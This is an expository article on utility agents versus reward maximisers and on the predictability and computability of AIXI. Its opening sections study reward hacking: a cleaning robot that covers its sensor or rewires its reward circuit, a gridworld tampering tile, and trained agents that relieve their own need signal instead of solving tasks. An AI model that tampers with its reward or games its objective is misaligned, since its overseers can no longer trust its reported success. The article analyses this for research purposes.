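# Agents that maximise utility over world states and learners that optimise reward: how predictable and how computable they are

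## Rewards, utilities and world states

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Its designers can set that goal in different ways. A world-state utility agent has a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, and it plans to bring about the states with the highest numbers. A reward maximiser receives a number at every step, called a reward signal, and plans for the largest total. A reward-trained learner is a system, such as a neural network, that acts as its training has shaped it, with reward used only to adjust its parameters. The three often behave alike, but their behaviour differs once an agent can interfere with how its success is measured.

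The comparison has one source in neuroscience and another in ethics. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever when the only reward was a pulse of current in the brain. In a related test, described in Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999), a hungry rat stopped where it received the current and never went on to the food. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a person would enter a machine that could supply any experience they wanted. Everitt and Hutter (2016) applied the question to artificial agents in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, and argued that a reward maximiser would enter the machine but an agent with a utility function over world states would not.

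### Agent and environment

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, an agent and an environment exchange signals in steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and, in most designs, a reward. The history is the sequence so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. A policy maps every history to an action or to a probability for each action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on ideal agents, gives these definitions.

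One example is a robot in charge of a single room. Each time step is a day, and there is new dust on the floor every morning. Every evening, a sensor reports "dirt" or "no dirt". The robot can wait, which uses no energy, or clean, which uses 0.3 units of energy and works nine times in ten. It can also put a cloth over the sensor, which uses 0.1 units and makes the sensor report "no dirt" from then on. A small circuit calculates the reward, which is 1 for a report of "no dirt" or 0 for "dirt", minus the energy used that day. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess and might therefore close its eyes.

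*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, starts from an easier case in which the agent receives the state of the environment at each step, and that state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The robot has less information. Once the cloth is in place, the robot receives the same report whether the floor is dirty or clean, and it can learn that the report has become worthless only from the history, which includes the act of covering. In the general case, no summary of the past is simpler than the full history.

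Since actions have uncertain results, a planner weighs each result by its probability. Cleaning brings a reward of 0.7 on nine days in ten and −0.3 on the tenth, so its expected reward is 0.6. To compare plans that run over many days, the planner also discounts, multiplying later rewards by powers of a number γ between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0, only today's reward counts, while with γ at 0.9, a steady reward of 1 a day adds up to 10. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward from a given history onward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) multiplies this total by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

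### What the objective takes as input

Everitt and Hutter give compact formulas for a single decision. B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward r in that state. The reward maximiser takes the action with the largest value of

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

summed over states and rewards. An agent with a utility function u over states takes the action with the largest value of

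V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s),

summed over states. The reward has dropped out of the second formula. Both agents need a world model, an internal account of how the world is and how it responds to actions, because the probabilities come from there.

An intermediate design applies a built-in function to the observations it expects. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, uses Daniel Dewey's term for it, the observation-utility maximiser. The robot example needs a fourth action to distinguish this agent from the reward maximiser. The robot can use 0.05 units of energy to bridge two contacts in the reward circuit, so that the circuit registers "no dirt" while the sensor still reports accurately to the robot.

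All three agents now score 1 for cleanliness, minus the energy used. Cleanliness is judged by the circuit's output for one agent, by a report of "no dirt" for another, and by whether the floor is clean according to the world model for the third. The expected scores for one day are as follows.

| Action | Objective over reward | Objective over observations | Objective over world states |
|---|---|---|---|
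| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cover the sensor | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Rewire the circuit | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Choice | Rewire | Cover | Clean |

If the circuit is sealed, the reward maximiser covers the sensor instead. If the cloth is also gone, all three agents clean, and each expects 0.60 from doing so. A tester therefore cannot tell the agents apart by watching them in a room without cloth or loose wiring.

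Looking further ahead makes tampering more attractive to the reward maximiser. With γ at 0.9, cleaning every day is worth 6 to it, and covering the sensor once is worth 9.9. If covering the sensor instead carried a one-time penalty of 2 units, a reward maximiser that cared only about today would clean, since 0.6 is more than −1, but one with γ above 0.8 would still cover the sensor. The world-state agent gains nothing from covering the sensor at any γ.

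The formalism does not class covering or rewiring as cheating. The textbook chapter places the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". An agent under this rule cannot set its own reward directly, but it can still cover the sensor with a cloth, because that is an ordinary action with an ordinary effect on the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of action can reach it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a gridworld with one tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number near 10¹⁶. The cloth and the tile are both similar to, but simpler than, the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent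 rewrite its own percepts before they reach it.

Reward hijacking occurs when an agent takes control of the process that produces its reward. Many authors call this "wireheading", a word that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces to brain-stimulation experiments on rats, and others call it "reward tampering". Definitions vary in scope. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reserves "wireheading" for interference with the physical implementation of reward, and classes a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes under imperfect perception. The 2025 paper includes any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, so covering a sensor with a cloth counts as well as tampering with the wiring. In specification gaming, the agent leaves the scoring process intact and scores well on the task as written, but misses what its designers meant. For example,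 a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make messes in order to clean them.

The observation agent leaves the circuit alone because it judges each plan's predicted outcome with its current scoring function, which gives a poor score to a plan to tamper with the scoring. *Embedded Agency* explains the general point. The protection does not extend to the sensor, because a false report of "no dirt" is still an observation, and the function rates it highly.

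In principle, the designers could fix this without referring to world states, by writing a function over whole histories that gives no credit for "no dirt" once the robot has used the cloth. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that the true objective always has an equivalent in terms of actions and observations, but that this equivalent often involves long, complicated dependencies and is too hard to use in practice. For the robot, it would have to cover every way of blinding a sensor.

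An objective over world states avoids those problems but has others. Someone must write the function, which is easy for a clean floor and hard for a goal such as human happiness. Everitt and Hutter add that the agent evaluates the function on its own internal representation of the state. If that representation is a large set of numbers in a neural network, the designers may not know which of them represent the floor. The world model can also be wrong, and an agent that wrongly believes dust vanishes under a cloth will cover the dust with one. The design removes the agent's motive to corrupt the evidence, but it does not prevent specification gaming.

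### Training by reward and planning for reward

The agents in the table all predict the outcome of each action and choose the action with the best one. Training by reward instead uses the results of actions already taken. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the system acts, and the algorithm records the reward and changes the parameters so that actions that preceded high reward become more probable. The algorithm uses reward to compute the update, but the trained policy need not represent reward.

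The arithmetic shows how far this can lead from planning. Let the robot's policy have one adjustable parameter for each action, with a standard formula (the softmax) turning the parameters into probabilities. The expected push on the parameter for action a is then proportional to

π(a) · (q(a) − v),

where π(a) is the current probability of the action, q(a) its expected reward and v the average reward under the current policy. Suppose that the robot starts out waiting, cleaning and covering with equal probability. The average reward is 0.5, the push towards covering is a third of 0.4, or 0.13, and the push towards cleaning is only 0.03. Training leads this robot to the cloth.

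Now suppose the trainers keep the cloth locked away until the robot cleans on 98 days in 100. Once the cloth is available, the robot still cleans on 98 days in 100, waits on one and tries the cloth on one. The push towards covering falls to 0.003, less than a fortieth of its earlier value. If the robot never tries the cloth, the push is zero, and the robot keeps cleaning however much reward the cloth would have brought. A reward maximiser with an accurate world model would cover the sensor on the first morning it found the cloth.

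The textbook chapter's statement that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward" is a fair description of an ideal learner that tries everything without end. The chapter's guarantee for learning values from averaged returns holds only as the number of visits to each state approaches infinity, and no real training run meets that condition.

A reward-trained learner can still pursue reward. The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* points to meta-learning, in which training can produce a network that itself runs a learning algorithm. This inner algorithm may optimise reward even if the outer one only adjusted parameters. An agent without a world model can also pursue reward. Kim and Lee describe an agent, AIQI, that neither simulates nor plans. It predicts the return that would follow each action and, apart from occasional random exploration, takes the action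 with the highest prediction, so reward still governs its choices as it makes them.

Hijacking can also arise without any planning for reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and gave them an internal signal of need that they could relieve by themselves. In both tasks the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the study checked, so an ideal maximiser would have had no reason to hijack the signal. A modest penalty for relieving the need this way was enough to get the agents to solve the task again. Knowing that reward shaped a system is therefore not enough to determine whether it will tamper with its signal.

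Part of the confusion comes from using "reward" for both the signal that updates an agent and the thing the agent tries to achieve. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx calls this double use a puzzle and proposes separating the two roles by treating the signal as evidence about what the agent values.

### Prediction and cost

For each of these designs, we can ask what an observer who knows the objective can predict and how much computation the agent would need.

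Knowing an agent's goal is different from knowing its actions. *Embedded Agency* compares this to planning a drive through a new city, where a traveller chooses the route in advance and leaves the individual steps for later. An observer of the world-state robot can expect a clean floor without predicting individual brush strokes. An observer of the reward maximiser can expect high reward, but must also know what the agent would give up to use the cloth, the state of the wiring and the discount factor to predict the state of the floor. Even high reward is not a safe prediction for the reward-trained robot, because much depends on whether it encountered the cloth in training.

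A problem is intractable if a program can solve it in principle, but the computation needed grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. With γ at 0.9, everything after day 44 carries less than one per cent of the total weight, so a robot could reasonably plan 44 days ahead. Kim and Lee call such a cut-off the effective horizon. Four actions and two possible reports give eight branches a day, so 44 days produce 8⁴⁴ histories, more than 10³⁹. A computer eight times as fast could plan only one more day ahead in the same time. This robot can avoid the calculation because its days are so alike that a few cases represent them all, but that isn't true of most environments.

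A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. *Embedded Agency* calls AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser that weighs every computable environment, uncomputable, but describes exact Bayesian estimation as "very often intractable in cases of interest". Faster machines and clever shortcuts help with an intractable calculation, but no machine can run an uncomputable agent exactly. Researchers therefore know about such an agent's behaviour only from proofs, and any program based on it is an approximation.

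## An ideal reward maximiser: AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans to maximise its total reward in an environment it knows nothing about at the start. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, arguing that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and developed it in a book in 2005. AIXI uses the reward maximiser's planning rule but gets its probabilities from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, whereas the cleaning robot started with a world model that already contained the right ones.

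### Solomonoff's universal prior

In work published in 1964 and 1978, Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol of a sequence without knowing what produces it. A predictor needs a prior, which is a degree of belief in each possible explanation before any data arrive. In Solomonoff's approach, each explanation is a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

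Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the prior in terms of coin flips. Write the results of fair coin flips on the machine's input tape, and ask how likely the output is to begin with a given string x. The flips spell out a particular 3-bit program with probability 1/8 and a particular 5-bit program with probability 1/32. A program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits therefore contributes 2^−ℓ(q), and the universal prior is

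ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q),

summed over the programs whose output begins with x. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, and shorter programs have more. The probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output.

If a program generates the sequence, the predictions become accurate. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct symbol. Over the whole infinite sequence, the squared errors add up to at most ½ · ln 2 · K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If K is 100, the limit is about 34.7, so the predictor can give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less at most 138 times. A similar bound holds for random sequences, as long as a program can compute their probabilities.

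K depends on the machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. But any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. A 20-bit translator raises the limit in the example by about 7. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that prediction works with any universal machine, but show that this is not true of AIXI.

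### The formula

For an agent, a hypothesis about the environment must be a program that takes actions as input and returns percepts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of AIXI in one line. With eₜ again standing for the percept at step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^−ℓ(q).

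The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- U is the universal machine and q is a program. The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ means that q, given these actions, outputs exactly these percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that do so. It covers the past as well as the future, so a program that gets a single past percept wrong contributes nothing.
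- [rₜ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the current step t to the final step m, the end of the agent's lifetime.
- Σ(eₘ) averages over the possible percepts at the final step, and max(aₘ) picks the best final action for each history that might come before it. The same pair of operations then applies to the step before, and so on back to step t. Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent will have seen each percept before it chooses the next action.
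- "arg max" at the front returns the best action itself, where "max" would return its value.

Each program here is deterministic, but AIXI can still handle noise because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. AIXI is uncomputable, so the formula defines the agent but does not give an algorithm for running it.

### An example with two programs

Suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, and the agent can go left or right. Under a 3-bit program, going left earns a reward of 0.6 and going right earns 0. Under a 5-bit program, going left earns 0 and going right earns 1. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 once scaled to add up to 1. The scaling does not change the choice, because it divides every action's value by the same number.

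With one step left to live, AIXI compares

left: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

and goes left. Now suppose it has another step after all, and that going left paid 0. The 3-bit program predicted 0.6, so it drops out of the sum, and the 5-bit program holds all the remaining weight. Left is now worth 0 and right is worth 1, so AIXI goes right. This is the only way AIXI learns. It has no separate learning rule, and its beliefs change because programs that contradict the history no longer count.

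If AIXI plans for two steps from the start, it takes this learning into account. If the 3-bit program is correct, going left first leads to a reward of 0.6 on each step. If the 5-bit program is correct, the agent gets 0, switches and gets 1. The plan's expected total reward is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.16. An agent that had to commit to left on both steps would expect only 0.96. The difference of 0.2 is the value of being able to react to the first percept, which the formula captures by alternating max and Σ.

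The lifetime m also affects behaviour. Hutter gives the example of an agent that earns l days of paid holiday for √l days of unpaid work in a row. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then collect reward for 100. With an infinite lifetime, it is always better to work a little longer first, so the agent works forever and collects nothing. Hutter derived this for an agent that knows the rule, and expected AIXI to fail in the same way once it had learned the rule. Many later papers avoid the problem by discounting future rewards.

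### Claims of optimality

In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve tasks in significantly fewer steps. He labelled this a claim, not a theorem, and could prove only weaker results.

As the history grows, AIXI's probabilities for the next percepts converge to the true ones, given the actions it actually takes. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter also proved a balanced version, in which no policy has a higher average value across all environments, weighted by the universal prior. This is nearly true by definition, because AIXI maximises that average. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence in 2007, so AIXI has the highest possible score on it.

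AIXI may still not do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter uses a simple example to show why no agent could do so in every environment. In one environment, choosing 1 as the first action brings a reward of 1 forever, and choosing 0 brings nothing forever. In a second environment, the rewards are reversed. Whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, it will never get any reward in one of the two environments.

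Hutter proved that agents of this type approach the best possible average reward, a property called self-optimisation, if they consider only a restricted class of environments and some policy can do so throughout that class. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, which AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a summary, nevertheless lists self-optimisation among AIXI's properties.

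Laurent Orseau proved in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, that AIXI can fail to eventually act optimally, even from the situation its own history has led to.

### Bad universal priors

This is because AIXI learns only about what it tries. A variation on the two-program example shows how a bad start can last. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, and going left gives a reward of 0.6 a day under both programs. Under the 3-bit program, going right even once permanently ends all reward. Under the 5-bit program, going right gives a reward of 1 every day.

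Going left is worth 0.6 a day and going right only 0.2, so AIXI goes left. It receives 0.6, as both programs predicted, so the weights don't change and it goes left every day after that. If the 5-bit program is correct, AIXI receives 0.4 a day less than it would by going right. On a different universal machine, the lengths of the two programs could be swapped. Going right would then be worth 0.8 a day, and AIXI would go right on the first day.

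Leike and Hutter turned this into a general theorem. For any computable policy, however foolish, and any small positive number ε, they construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They then build a new universal prior that gives this environment weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01, almost any expected reward is enough. Experience can't correct the belief while AIXI follows the policy, because the two parts of the prior make identical predictions until it departs. The paper calls this a dogmatic prior.

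A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform worse than chance. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while tossing a coin would get about half right. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead avoids this because it ignores later losses, and it makes a finite number of errors on any computable sequence.

A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a finite lifetime. Each program on the new machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All these strings are equally likely, so every action has the same expected result throughout the agent's life, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

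AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, including one that never does anything, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. They take any policy and any supposedly better rival, and find a history after which the two act differently. They build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's next action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it is not at least as good everywhere.

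The balanced version does exclude some policies, but which ones depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI built on one universal machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an intelligence measure based on another. Conversely, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure is based on a suitable machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in these proofs are unnatural. A natural machine might behave better, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a standard reference machine can imitate each other using short translators. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The translator that lets the reference machine imitate the dogmatic one has to contain the dogmatic policy, so it is shortest when the policy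 is simple. The test would therefore protect least against simple dogmatic policies, and somebody would still have to choose the reference machine.

Adding exploration works better. An agent using Thompson sampling repeatedly draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that such an agent comes to act optimally whichever universal prior it starts with. BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of exploration, has a similar but weaker guarantee. But exploring makes an agent less safe. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of optimality by walking into a trap, because its choices there make little difference to the reward it can still get.

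### Predicting what AIXI will do

An observer who knows only that AIXI maximises reward cannot predict any of its actions. Leike and Hutter prove that if the lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows exactly that policy. The observer also needs to know the universal machine, which sets the prior. Given that machine, the formula determines every action except when there is a tie.

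Whichever universal machine is used, AIXI's estimate of the reward it will get from its own policy converges to the true value. In the left-or-right example, the estimate is right from the first day, since AIXI expects 0.6 and gets 0.6. Its mistake is about the action it never takes, so an observer who only compared its forecasts with the rewards it received would not detect the mistake.

A commenter in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests starting the agent with a learning phase instead of searching for the one correct prior. During this phase, an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try things. In the example, one forced step to the right would refute the 3-bit program. But under a different prior, the imagined disaster could come after a later step, so the length of the phase would depend on the prior. The operator would also need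 to know which actions are safe, because some environments do contain traps.

### An agent outside its environment

The definition also assumes that the agent is not part of the world it acts on. Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines that exchange actions and percepts on shared tapes, while each computes on a tape the other cannot reach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to a video game player, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to change how the player thinks.

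Suppose a robot running AIXI could drill into its own processor. A program in its mixture can predict that drilling leads to zero reward, or that the percepts stop, which Leike and Hutter mention as one way to represent death. But no program can represent drilling as changing how the robot chooses its later actions. The formula has a "max" at every future step, so AIXI always plans as if it will go on choosing the best action, whatever happens to the hardware. AIXI can, however, model ways of taking control of its reward signal, because that signal comes from the environment.

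Even dangers that AIXI can represent may be hard to learn about in time. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. Since the robot can't learn to recharge after it has stopped, he concludes that it needs some built-in ability to survive.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to model the agent as part of the world is to use the same programs to predict both its actions and its percepts. Hutter mentioned this in 2003 as an alternative to AIXI that he had not been able to rule out. Wyeth and Hutter define it precisely and call it joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the complete history of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as a single sequence. To evaluate an action, it predicts which percept is likely to come next in a sequence that contains that action.

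As a result, the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. For example, two hypotheses might start with equal weight, one giving the agent a 90 per cent chance of going left and the other a 10 per cent chance. If the agent goes left, joint AIXI weights them at 0.9 and 0.1 before any percept arrives. Ordinary AIXI keeps the weights equal, because its programs receive actions as inputs and are not weighted by how well they predict them.

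Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter test it on what may be the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI succeeds here because some short program copies actions into rewards and so always predicts the percepts correctly. The probability that AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct sequence of rewards therefore never falls below that program's initial weight.

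For joint AIXI, they prove that for some sequences of actions the corresponding probability falls to zero as the history grows. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before. On some of these sequences, Solomonoff's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the repetition, although a person would spot it at once. A hypothesis about the joint history has to predict the actions too, so one that correctly predicts the repetition can lose weight to others that predicted the actions better.

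The repair is to normalise the predictor by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, the remaining 0.3 belongs to programs that have stopped producing output. Normalising changes the figures to about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that produces percepts without end, whatever the actions, including on the sequences where the original version fails. The original version must therefore have failed because of the missing probability, since normalising would not have removed a lasting belief in the wrong reward.

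Both results assume the worst case for prediction, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because none of joint AIXI's hypotheses can reproduce the calculation that chooses its real actions, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions. But a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequences, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Whether normalisation helps when the environment is random is also an open problem, though Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to help.

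Wyeth and Hutter regard another design, reflective AIXI, as more promising. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built it by giving the programs in the mixture access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what such programs will output. The agent then belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so it can have accurate beliefs about its own actions and need not treat them as an adversary's. The design still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

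## What AIXI would cost to compute

AIXI predicts by summing over programs, then uses those predictions to plan its next action by alternately maximising and averaging over future steps. No program can compute the sum exactly, even with unlimited time. A program can do the planning once it has the predictions, but each further step it looks ahead multiplies the work. Other designs may avoid one of these calculations and still need the other.

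### Summing over programs

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a simple way to approximate the universal prior. A machine runs every program in parallel, giving each a little more time in turn, and adds a program's weight to a running total once that program has printed the history. The total never falls, and it approaches the true value. But the machine can never compute how close the total is, because a short program with a large weight may still be running.

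Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior itself. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the weight of the programs that print the history followed by a 1, divided by the weight of all programs that print the history. Both weights grow as the machine runs, so the ratio can rise or fall with more computing time even though the history stays the same. Suppose two 4-bit programs have printed the history so far, and one of them prints a 1 next. The estimate is 0.5. Then a slower 3-bit program prints the history followed by a 0, and the estimate drops to 0.25. Later, a 2-bit program prints the history followed by a 1, and the estimate rises to 0.625.

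No algorithm, however clever, can compute the exact predictions. If some program could, a slightly longer program could call it at every step and print whichever symbol it gave the lower probability. On this endless sequence, the predictor would give the correct symbol a probability of at most one half at every step. But a program generates the sequence, so Solomonoff's bound allows only a limited number of such failures, such as the 138 in the earlier example with a 100-bit program.

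*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the same idea to the agent. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, and AIXI's mixture would give it some weight w above zero. While AIXI follows its own policy, its forecast of its reward converges to the true value, 0, and eventually falls below w. Doing something else is worth at least w, because the environment has predicted every percept correctly and so has lost no weight. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction, so AIXI is not computable.

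The proof works for every universal machine, with discounting or with a finite lifetime. For any single lifetime there are only finitely many policies, so a finite table of the right actions exists. But the theorem rules out one program that finds the right actions for every lifetime.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts them by how many alternations between "there is" and "for every" are needed to define them in terms of a condition that a program can check.

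A program eventually stops if there is a step at which it has stopped. We can check each step, so running a program for long enough will confirm that it stops if it does, but no amount of running can confirm that it never stops. Whether a program goes on printing forever is a harder question, because running it can't confirm either answer. The answer is yes if, for every number n, there is a step by which the program has printed n symbols.

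The question about stopping is limit computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. The program guesses "no" and changes to "yes" if it sees the other program stop. Its guess changes at most once and ends up right, but someone who sees "no" after a billion steps cannot know whether it is final. No program can answer the question about printing forever in this way. Leike and Hutter point out that ordinary machines cannot approach anything that is not limit computable, and they argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable if it is to guide practical research.

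AIXI as Hutter first defined it does not meet the standard, partly because actions can tie. If two actions are worth 0.50 and 0.48, increasingly accurate estimates will eventually show which is better. If both are worth exactly 0.50, the order of the estimates may keep changing, and the agent's choice may change with it. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose value is always within some small number ε of the best. The agent can then estimate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the highest. Since ε can shrink towards zero over time, the agent loses very little value.

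The rest of the problem comes from programs that stop producing percepts. For an agent with an infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition of value counts only the rewards in futures that continue forever, so the agent has to answer the harder of the two questions above. The definition also leads to strange choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original definition gives the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter instead define value recursively, as the expected reward at this step plus the value of whatever follows. This definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the first action and no longer needs to know whether the world will continue forever.

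With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable on every universal machine. The results for the different versions are as follows.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Uncomputable, at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
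| AIXI, infinite horizon, original values | Not limit computable on some machines, at most two levels above | Not limit computable on some machines, at most one level above |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive values | Uncomputable, at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

AIXI is uncomputable because it doesn't know which program it is dealing with. An agent that knows its environment and discounts the future in a computable way, as in the first row, can stop planning once later rewards add up to almost nothing. It can then work out a nearly optimal action and know that it has finished.

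Even the limit-computable version of AIXI is undecidable on some universal machines, so no program is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal action in finite time. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment in which an observation gives the number of a program. One action gives a reward of ½ at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the numbered program eventually stops, but if the program never stops, the environment ends. They choose a prior that gives this environment four times the weight of the ordinary universal mixture. The right action is then worth at least 1/8 more than the wrong one, so an agent within 1/9 of the best possible value must choose correctly. Its choices would reveal which programs stop, which no program can decide in every case.

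Someone could still write a program whose actions approach those of this agent as it gets more running time. But a user who interrupted the program could not tell how much longer it needed. The same applies to a version of BayesExp (the agent with added bursts of exploration) that Leike and Hutter show to be limit computable.

### Planning over futures

Suppose that an agent already has perfect predictions. It can take 4 actions and receive 16 different percepts, which is as many as four yes-or-no sensors can produce, and it plans 10 steps ahead. Each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 4 × 16 = 64, so there are

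64¹⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

futures to compare. A computer that evaluated a billion of them every second would take more than 36 years to choose one action. To look 11 steps ahead, it would need over 2,300 years.

Faster computers help very little. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. If this search benefited from all of that growth, it could look one step further ahead every 22 months. The paper also notes that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently.

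Planning takes much less computation if the agent can see the complete state of the world at every step, as in the Markov decision process of Sutton and Barto's textbook. With 1,000 states, and 4 actions that can each lead to 16 of them, there are as many possible futures as before. But two histories that end in the same state have the same prospects, so the planner only has to store one value per state. Working backwards from the last step, it does 64,000 multiplications of a probability by a value at each step, or 640,000 for ten steps.

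With an infinite horizon, the values are the solution to a linear program, a problem in which a sum has to be as small or as large as possible under a set of linear constraints:

minimise Σ v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Here v(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The example has 1,000 unknown values and 4,000 constraints. In each state, an action is optimal if its constraint holds with equality.

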